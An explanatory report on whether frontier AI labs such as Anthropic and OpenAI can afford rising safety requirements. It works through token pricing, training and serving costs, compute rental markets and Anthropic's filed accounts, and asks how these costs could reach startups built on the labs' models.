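# Whether frontier AI labs can afford rising safety requirements, and what that means for startups built on their models

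## How are frontier labs, their safety duties and the startups that use their models connected?

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs sell access to their models to the public and to other businesses, and thousands of startups have built products on these models. A downstream startup is one whose product runs on a model that another company trained.

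Labs also give up money, computing capacity, model capability and time to reduce the risk of harm from their models. For example, they may pay a tester's salary or delay a release by a month, though the delay is harder to value in money. Laws, incidents and the labs' own policies have been increasing this burden. It is not clear that every lab can bear it, or that it will ultimately fall on the labs. Startups that use their models may bear part of it, financially or in other ways.

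### From a subscription to a data centre

Coding assistants are the clearest example of the chain because journalists have uncovered a fair amount about their finances. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, was an independent startup until SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Its individual plans started at $20 a month in June 2026, according to a price comparison by Amplifying.

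When a developer who pays the $20 asks the assistant to fix a bug, Cursor's software gathers the relevant code and sends it, with the request, to a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It uses an API, the paid interface between a startup's software and a lab's model. The lab bills by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. Anthropic's public price list, *Pricing*, estimates that a token is about four characters of English. Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

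The price list includes a worked example, a one-hour coding session with 50,000 tokens in and 15,000 out. The input costs 25 cents and the output 37.5 cents, so the tokens come to 62.5 cents. (Anthropic adds 8 cents if it also hosts the session. A startup that runs its own software would not pay that.)

A developer who runs twenty such sessions in a month therefore costs the startup $12.50 in tokens, which leaves $7.50 of the $20. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product. If tokens were the only direct cost, it would be 37.5%. At forty sessions, the tokens cost $25 but the startup still collects $20, so the gross margin would be minus 25%.

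This is a simplification, partly because Anthropic negotiates discounts with large buyers, but the real Cursor had the same problem. Newcomer reported that some individual developers used their subscriptions so heavily that Cursor had to pay Anthropic huge bills. Business customers, who paid partly by use, were much better for its margins. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Cursor's gross margin was minus 23%, according to The Information, and it turned positive only later. The same article warns that some startups book part of their spending on models as marketing, which makes the gross margin look better without changing the overall loss.

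The cost of a session depends a lot on which model the startup picks. The table shows the price of the same session on five of Anthropic's models. The price for Fable 5.2, the most capable one open to all customers, comes from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The last column is only a rough guide, because a stronger model may need more or fewer tokens for the same job.

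| Claude model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Tokens for one session | Gross margin on $20 at twenty sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.125 | 87.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.25 | 75% |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.50 | 50% |
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $0.625 | 37.5% |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $1.00 | 0% |

Startups and labs both like to quote annualised revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Cognition, the still-independent maker of the coding agent Devin, put its own figure at close to $900 million in September 2026, or about $75 million a month, as Riley (2026) reported in *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*. The company had not yet earned that sum over a full year. Annualised revenue is also a poor basis for comparing labs because they do not all count it the same way, as Patience (2026) points out in *Edition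 15*.

On the lab's side of the $12.50, Anthropic has to pay for training, the computation that produces a model, before that model earns anything. It also has to pay for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Training is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers there are, while inference is mostly a variable cost, which grows with use. A hypothetical $1 billion training run adds $10 to each coding session if spread over 100 million sessions, but only 10 cents if spread over 10 billion. The inference cost per session barely changes. Safety costs can also be fixed or variable. Testing a model before release costs the same however many people use it, but a filter that checks every request costs more as requests increase.

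Training and inference both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business news site Yicai. At that rate, about $7.25 of the developer's $12.50 goes to cloud companies, chipmakers and data-centre owners. The 58% is a company-wide average that includes training future models, so answering this developer's requests may have cost much less.

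What remains has to cover staff, research and all other operating costs. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after every operating cost, and Anthropic's was about minus 3% that quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes the two figures behind this calculation from the company's share-sale filing: revenue of just under $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Companies also publish adjusted margins that leave out some costs. According to Patience, Anthropic had given investors an adjusted figure of 11% for the same quarter, so a claim about whether a lab is profitable is hard to interpret without knowing which margin it uses.

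The compute bill also varies less with usage than the description of inference suggests. Labs reserve capacity through compute commitments, contracts that oblige them to pay for it in future years. Anthropic has one with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though InterCapital notes that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. While the contract runs, Anthropic owes that rent however much developers use its models. It can rent capacity at short notice instead, but according to the filing quoted by Rijo, this currently costs significantly more.

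SpaceX owns Cursor and rents computers to Anthropic, so when a Cursor user sends a request to Claude, part of the payment can end up back with Cursor's parent company. According to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. The companies that link customers to data centres are often each other's suppliers, customers and rivals at the same time.

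### Labs with different sources of money

OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their money from customers who pay to use their models and the rest from investors, so any new safety cost has to come from one of those two sources. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* argues that Anthropic is more exposed than OpenAI if companies cut their AI budgets, because it relies more on business customers. Two customers supplied around a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Patience cites.

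Google and Meta train frontier models inside much larger companies whose profits come chiefly from advertising. They could run a model at a loss for years, and the cost of a safety team would hardly show in the group's accounts. Google sells its Gemini models and also rents computers to a competitor, Anthropic, which has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, Rijo reports. Meta has no cloud business. In autumn 2026 it released a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later gave away another, Muse Spark Open. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either.

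Muse Spark Open is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published its parameters (the numbers set during training) so others can run it without the developer's API. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, all from Chinese developers, are also open-weight. Cursor built its Composer models on these three, and The Decoder reports that running Composer 1.5 costs Cursor significantly less than buying access to Anthropic's large models. Once the parameters are published, the developer cannot raise the price of the copies, add a filter to them or recall them. A startup that runs its own copy therefore avoids most of the effects a lab's safety costs could have on it, but it has to arrange its own computing and any safeguards its product needs.

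Because of these differences, one lab's accounts are limited evidence about the others. Anthropic's finances are unusually visible because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. But conclusions about how much Anthropic can spend on safety may be quite wrong for Google and are at best suggestive for OpenAI.

### Where safety requirements come from

A lab may have to take a safety measure because the law requires it, because the lab promised it in a published policy, or because someone whose money the lab needs insists on it.

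Law here includes statutes, government orders to a single company, and lawsuits by injured people. Earlier in 2026, US government directives took two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*). A lab cannot opt out of a law, but its competitors usually have to comply too, which limits its competitive disadvantage, unless they operate where the law does not apply.

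A published policy works differently, because the lab writes it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties extra safety rules to thresholds that the company defines. One threshold concerns AI speeding up AI research. As 吕 explains it, the company would cross this threshold if AI sped up progress enough to fit two years' worth, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In November 2026 Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition, but said it had not found that any existing model does. A lab can rewrite its own policy, so the policy constrains it less than a statute would. But a company that misdescribes its safety practices to people buying its shares may have to defend itself in court.

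Anthropic voluntarily took on a legal duty by choosing to be a public benefit corporation. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

Customers, insurers and investors can also press labs to meet safety requirements. A bank that buys a coding assistant may ask who has tested the model and how long the lab keeps the bank's code. A lab can lose sales over such questions. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions data-retention issues with Fable when explaining Anthropic's slower third quarter. An insurer can make record-keeping or outside testing a condition of cover. Investors could ask for the same, but much of their pressure works against safety spending.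 *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. They also need better models to keep customers from moving to open-weight models that can be cheaper to run. Customers and investors can therefore create safety requirements while also giving labs a reason to spend less on meeting them.

### Price, access and legal duty

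A lab's safety costs can reach a startup by three routes, the most obvious being higher token prices. Anthropic's price list offers an example of a surcharge, although for location and not safety: it charges 10% more to keep a request's processing within the United States. For the developer with twenty Opus 5 sessions, that raises the startup's token bill from $12.50 to $13.75. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller recovers by raising its price. If the startup keeps its own price at $20, it absorbs the extra $1.25 and its pass-through is zero, whereas charging $21.25 would pass on the whole increase.

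The list has no such line for safety. Any testing and filtering costs that a lab passes on are part of the general price, which has been falling. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did, as Franzen reports, and it comes with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. The price cut might have been larger without those safeguards, or Anthropic may have absorbed their cost, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

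Access is easier to observe. Anthropic also sells the model underneath Fable 5.2 as Mythos 5.2, without those cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but only to organisations it has authorised, as Gangwar describes. The two cost the same per token. For a startup that sells a tool for finding security holes in code, as Cognition does, authorisation may therefore matter more than the token price. A lab can also delay or withdraw a model, and then every startup that had planned around it has to change its plans.

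A startup can face new legal duties even when its token price and model access stay the same. A law may place obligations on the business that offers an AI product to users as well as on the lab that trained the model. A lab can also pass its own obligations on through its API contract, for instance by requiring the startup to check who its users are or to keep records of what they do. The startup then needs legal advice, record-keeping and possibly an audit. Most of these costs are fixed, so they are hardest on companies with few customers. If the work cost $100,000 a year, that would be $100 per customer for a startup with a thousand customers and 10 cents per customer for one with a million.

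## What does it cost to train and serve a frontier model?

Almost every estimate of a lab's costs starts from the price of using one chip for one hour. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimated what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, it assumed $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At $2.50 an hour, one chip running all year costs about $22,000.

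### The final training run

Training a model takes a huge number of simple arithmetic operations. Dividing that number by what one chip can do in a second gives the chip-seconds needed, and the rest is conversion into hours and dollars:

Training cost = operations needed ÷ (effective operations per chip-second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) and each chip performs 10¹⁵ per second. The run would take 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 278 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $694 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish it in 116 days. The largest run on Epoch AI's list of known runs, for Grok 4, took about half as many operations. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the newest models may well have needed more than 10²⁷.

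The cost depends heavily on how busy the chips are. They spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so they fall well short of the peak speed their makers advertise. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) apply the same formula to an Nvidia chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. They assume the chip reaches 15% to 35% of that peak in the main phase of training, and less in reinforcement learning, when a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. At 25% of peak, the 10²⁷-operation run would take about 1.1 billion hours on that chip and cost $2.8 billion. The $694 million figure therefore assumes a newer chip, which would probably rent for more than $2.50 an hour.

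Another method starts from the size of the cluster. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the number of operations. It estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of both ranges give a cost of $130 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, and the high ends give $1.2 billion at $3. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but an outsider's estimate of a single run could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

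### Experiments, failed runs and staff

The final training run produces the model a lab releases. Before it, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that the lab never releases. Some runs fail. Denain and Wu compared final runs with all research computing at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that published their spending when they sold shares. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, against $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax, so final runs made up less than a quarter of the total at companies with very different budgets.

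If final runs took the same share of research computing spending as at OpenAI, a lab whose only final run of the year cost $694 million would spend about $7.2 billion on research computing in total. At MiniMax's share, it would spend $3.1 billion. Both shares are uncertain. OpenAI's relies on investor documents from September 2024, which projected the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading some research costs over two years. MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are excluded. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for the final run to make up most of the spending.

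A company that follows the leaders may be able to skip some experiments because it can see what worked. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way. Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's high ratio fits this explanation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If followers can develop similar models for much less, the leading labs will have trouble recovering their research spending through high prices.

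Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's projected 2025 costs, which total $9.7 billion, includes $4.1 billion for training compute and $2.7 billion for inference. Computing is therefore about 70% of the total, which leaves about $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has also improved, by about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year, close to the 3.5 times that Epoch AI reports. At 3.5 times a year, the cost of a $694 million training run would rise to $2.4 billion after one year and $8.5 billion after two.

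Other estimates are lower. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the hardware and energy cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds roughly a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. The chart includes only models with a cost estimate, so it may be missing the most expensive recent ones. Given this range of estimates, it would be unwise to plan on costs growing at a constant 3.5 times a year.

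### What an answer costs

Once the model exists, every answer takes chip time. The serving formula is similar to the one for training:

Cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × share of time in use) × 1,000,000

A chip that generates 1,000 tokens a second produces 3.6 million an hour. If the chip costs $2.50 an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.69. If customers keep it busy only half the time, the lab still pays for the whole hour, so the cost per million tokens doubles to $1.39.

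Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Opus 5, but it may keep much less than $24 of that. The $24 figure assumes that each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, which may be far too high because a large model runs across many chips at once. At 100 tokens a second per chip, the cost is $6.94 per million.

Speed per chip depends heavily on batching, or processing many users' requests together. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In a batch, the chip can use one read for every user. Suppose a chip gives a single user 50 tokens a second, at $13.89 per million tokens. If it serves 40 users at once and gives each of them 25 tokens a second, its total rises to 1,000 tokens a second and the cost drops to $0.69 per million, but each user waits twice as long. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models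 and hardware, accounts for this tradeoff in a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt while keeping each agent's speed acceptable.

Idle capacity is harder to avoid because developers use coding assistants mostly during working hours, and a lab needs enough chips for the busiest hour. It can fill the quiet hours with research or with work that customers don't need immediately. It can also move jobs between chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign jobs to four families of chips across several clouds. Using a few percentage points more of its chips' capacity is worth a lot to a lab whose annual compute bill is in the tens of billions of dollars.

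Long contexts also raise the cost. The context is everything the model takes in with a request, including instructions, files and the earlier conversation. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, sends much of that material again at each step. If each of 20 steps adds 5,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has taken in 1.05 million tokens in total. At Opus 5's standard input price, that would cost $5.25, compared with 50 cents for 100,000 tokens.

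Labs avoid most of the repetition by caching, or storing the results of earlier processing. They usually charge much less for cached input. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, costs $0.10 per million cached input tokens, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*. But the stored results take up memory, so fewer users fit in each batch, and a long session still costs more to serve than a short one.

Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer. These reasoning tokens take chip time whether or not the user sees them, and so does a safety filter that runs on a separate model. The researcher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning improves models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If so, a lab pays for much of the improvement again each time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's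 argument but doubts that the cost stays high for long.

### Why cheaper tokens have not meant smaller bills

Epoch AI's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three, not eight. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year.

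Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the fast end, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, but now treats that work as weaker evidence, partly because it didn't account for reasoning tokens. Even the newer range could be too optimistic for everyday work, because small models trained on a larger model's answers tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

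Spending can rise even when the cost per token falls. A hypothetical lab that handles a billion requests a year, each using 2,000 tokens at a cost of $5 per million, has a serving bill of $10 million. The next year, the cost falls by 80%, to $1 per million, but the number of requests doubles and customers ask for agents instead of chat. An agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to OpenRouter data quoted by NVIDIA, so the lab has to produce 60 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, and its bill is $60 million. If the customers want the newest model, which costs $5 per million as the old one did, the bill is $300 million.

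The cost of a fixed capability has fallen steeply in all these cases, but most customers move to better models and give them longer jobs. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage across the industry is growing faster than computing costs are falling. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about 3x per year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

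A safety cost that grows with tokens therefore grows with this total, even while the price per token is falling.

### Renting at short notice

Demand for computing appears to be growing faster than supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity to serve agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth at about 10 times a year for token demand and 3 to 4 times for supply, with the warning that the two are difficult to compare. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so such a gap cannot be closed quickly.

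Rents rose sharply as a result. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40% in about five months. By early 2026, providers had no on-demand capacity left for any type of chip, and customers who had some would not give it up. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) found that the spot price (the price for immediate use) of the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour that spring. IntuitionLabs checked providers' list prices in October and found several still rising.

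The last column of the table puts some of these H100 prices into the serving formula, at 1,000 tokens a second and full use.

| H100 rental terms | Date | Price per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | October 2025 | $1.70 | $0.47 |
| One-year contract | March 2026 | $2.35 | $0.65 |
| Lambda, list price | October 2026 | $3.99 | $1.11 |
| Amazon, prepaid block | October 2026 | $5.97 | $1.66 |
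| Amazon, on demand | October 2026 | $6.88 | $1.91 |

The table's rows come from different months and different sellers, so comparing them overstates the savings from a long contract. On Amazon's price list, paying in advance was 13% cheaper than renting on demand. A lab renting 100,000 chips would also negotiate the price.

Even in a calmer market, suppliers have a reason to charge more for short rentals. A company that rents out chips for a month then has to find another customer at an unknown price, and better chips may be on sale by then. A contract of several years removes most of that risk and makes it easier to borrow money for construction. In a shortage, suppliers can also charge whatever the most desperate customer will pay. The premium can disappear when supply is plentiful. In October 2025, someone who had signed a long contract at $2.50 would have been paying well above the $1.70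 price of new one-year contracts.

Whether a lab should reserve chips or rent them at short notice depends on how steadily it will use them. Suppose a reserved chip costs $2.50 an hour, whether or not it is in use, and a chip rented at short notice costs $3.75. Reserving is cheaper only if the lab needs the chip more than two-thirds of the time (2.50 ÷ 3.75). A sensible lab would reserve enough chips for its steady demand and rent more for peaks.

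Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Demand probably outgrew the capacity the company had reserved, because the amount is too large to be explained by a brief peak in demand. If short-term capacity carried a 50% premium, the same capacity on multi-year terms would have cost about $3.3 billion, saving $1.7 billion in one quarter.

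Anthropic plans to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The danger is that demand may then slow. The company has committed to paying for years, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

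### What owning changes

A lab that owns its data centres pays most of their cost before serving any customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner spreads the $38 billion evenly over five years and ignores interest, the total cost is $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. Switching everything off would save only about a tenth of that, so an idle data centre costs almost as much as a full one, and serving an extra request with spare capacity costs the owner very little.

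Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, argues that companies that own their data centres have a lasting advantage. Meta and Alibaba build their own, and SpaceX also generates power, so their margins can grow as use grows. Gryc says that a lab that rents sees its costs rise along with revenue. That would be true if labs rented by the hour, but a multi-year commitment is also a fixed cost. A lab that has signed one gains from extra use in much the same way, although it owns nothing when the contract ends.

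Anthropic is moving to an arrangement in between, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Forlini reports rent of $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic expects to save money in the long term and wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and compete with it. In a shortage, these suppliers could serve their own AI products first.

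Whoever owns the chips carries the risk that they go out of date. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a rival buying chips three years from now will get 3.3 times as much computing for the same money. So far the shortage has protected owners, since rents for the ageing H100 rose in 2026. An owner can also rent out spare chips, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. That works well while computing is scarce, but if demand for AI fell, a lab trying to cover its costs this way would probably find other labs offering spare chips at the same time.

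## Do the labs' revenues cover their costs?

Anthropic's revenue roughly covers its operating costs at the moment, while OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. Anthropic has promised to pay for far more computing in the next few years than it uses now, so its present accounts are not enough to tell whether its revenue will keep covering its costs.

### Anthropic's profit and loss

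Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, included accounts up to the end of June. A week later Anthropic amended it to add third-quarter figures, which Rijo notes are unaudited.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
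| Operating margin | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's second quarter was its only profitable one of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on the $5 billion of computing it rented at short notice, and also on $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Either expense could account for the whole loss. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If the short-term computing carried a 50% premium, that premium came to about $1.7 billion.

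The adjusted margin leaves out the donation charge and the shares Anthropic gives its staff as pay, but still includes the expensive computing. The adjusted profit was $2.46 billion, about $3 billion better than the official result. The donation charge accounts for two-thirds of that difference, so pay in shares probably makes up most of the remaining $1 billion.

Neither item takes cash out of the company, so the adjusted figure better shows whether Anthropic can pay this quarter's bills. Over several years, though, it overstates Anthropic's financial strength, because employees would want higher salaries if they received no shares, and each new share reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company.

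Forecasts of these results have been both too low and too high. Anthropic told investors to expect an operating profit of $559 million in the second quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), but it made $974 million. In July, SemiAnalysis (2026) predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, which proved correct for adjusted profit but not for the official figure.

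### Why the net loss was so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 41 times its operating loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing agreements.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares, each worth $10. If the shares rise to $30, the investor's claim is worth $300, and the company has to record a $200 expense even though it has paid no cash. Anthropic recorded this kind of expense on its notes because investors valued the company more highly.

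The charge matters to shareholders because noteholders will own a more valuable slice of the company, but it doesn't use any of the money available for chips, salaries or safety testing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of about $80 billion, yet its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. It spent only $482 million of that on equipment and other long-lived assets (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Equipment spending is likely to rise a lot because Anthropic has started buying some of its own chips.

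### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to the leaked accounts that Cape Fear Advisors summarise. The company's costs per dollar of revenue therefore fell from $2.60 to about $2.09. The real improvement may be smaller, because only the newer figure is adjusted.

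OpenAI's growth may also have paused. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Two months is a short period, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Epoch AI says OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing for 2026, roughly equal to that annualised revenue.

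The two companies' revenues are harder to compare than their losses, because both sell partly through cloud companies that keep a share of what the customer pays. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. The lab records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross accounting, or $80 of revenue under net accounting. If its other costs are $70, it makes $10 either way, but its margin is 10% under gross accounting and 12.5% under net.

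In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios later reported that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's usual figure was $50 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67.8 billion, which is slightly less than OpenAI's higher figure but about a third more than its usual one. Futurum Group advised investors to work from net revenue because of this difference in accounting. The adjusted results in dollars, a profit of $2.5 billion and a loss of $10.9 billion, are safer to compare, though each company chooses its own adjustments.

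Outsiders can't tell whether model revenue covers model costs at Google and Meta, because advertising profits make up any difference. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that, despite those profits, Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Data centres are evidently so expensive that even one of the world's most profitable companies wants outside money for them.

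### Does each model earn back its cost?

A common defence of the labs' losses is that every model makes money, and the company loses money only because it is already training a bigger one. Suppose each model costs four times as much to train as the one before and, in the year after its training, earns twice its training cost after serving costs.

The lab's first model costs $1 billion to train. In the second year the lab collects $2 billion from it but spends $4 billion on its successor, for a loss of $2 billion. In the third year it collects $8 billion and spends $16 billion. The first two models each earned twice their training cost, but the annual loss has quadrupled to $8 billion. If the lab spends $16 billion again in the fourth year, instead of $64 billion, it collects $32 billion and makes a $16 billion profit. A lab in this position makes a profit in any year when the return on its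 last model (here a factor of two) is larger than the factor by which training costs grow.

Anthropic's accounts fit the first half of this argument. Kahn reports that in the first six months of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving customers. That leaves $13.9 billion, a gross margin of 85%. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* treats the margin as an answer to people who doubted the business. Before the filing, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes had estimated the margin at 44% and thought it needed to reach 70% (Morningstar, *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*).

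Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025. Even if the models on sale in early 2026 cost twice that, to allow for overruns and training in the new year, they earned it back within six months. This test counts all research computing. Counting only the final training runs, which Denain and Wu found were less than a quarter of the total at three companies, would make almost any popular model look profitable.

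The same $13.9 billion also covered the computing for the next models. Kahn puts this research computing at $9.7 billion for the half-year. That is probably too high, because Tully's figures imply that Anthropic spent no more than about $10 billion on all computing, including $2.4 billion for serving. Research computing would then have cost closer to $7 billion or $8 billion. On either estimate, some money was left after computing, but salaries and other costs slightly exceeded it, so Anthropic made a small operating loss.

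The argument is weaker as a reason to expect large profits later, because a lab that stopped training to live off its existing models would soon be selling outdated ones. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), so a lab that skipped a generation might lose much of its revenue within a year. Training the next model is therefore closer to a running cost than to an optional investment, and the operating margin, which includes that cost, is a better measure of whether the business is profitable.

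### The $895 billion

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, it has to pay about $447.5 billion of this by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's annual revenue is $67.8 billion, slightly less than the $69.8 billion in committed payments for that first year. This is less serious than it sounds because the payments include part of the ordinary cost of serving customers and training models. Adding them to current computing costs would count some costs twice. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $39.4 billion a year on computing. If the committed payments replaced all of that spending, its computing costs would rise by about $30 billion.

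Anthropic's other costs, excluding the donation charge and stock-based pay, were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or $18.5 billion a year at that rate. Adding the $69.8 billion brings the cash it would need to about $88 billion. To cover that, its revenue would have to be 30% above the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew by 47% in that quarter.

Anthropic could end up paying more or less than the $895.4 billion total. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that set no fixed dollar amount. About $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The SpaceX contract, which has a 90-day exit clause, is probably one of them. If Anthropic left that contract at the end of September 2027, it would avoid 20 monthly payments totaling $25 billion.

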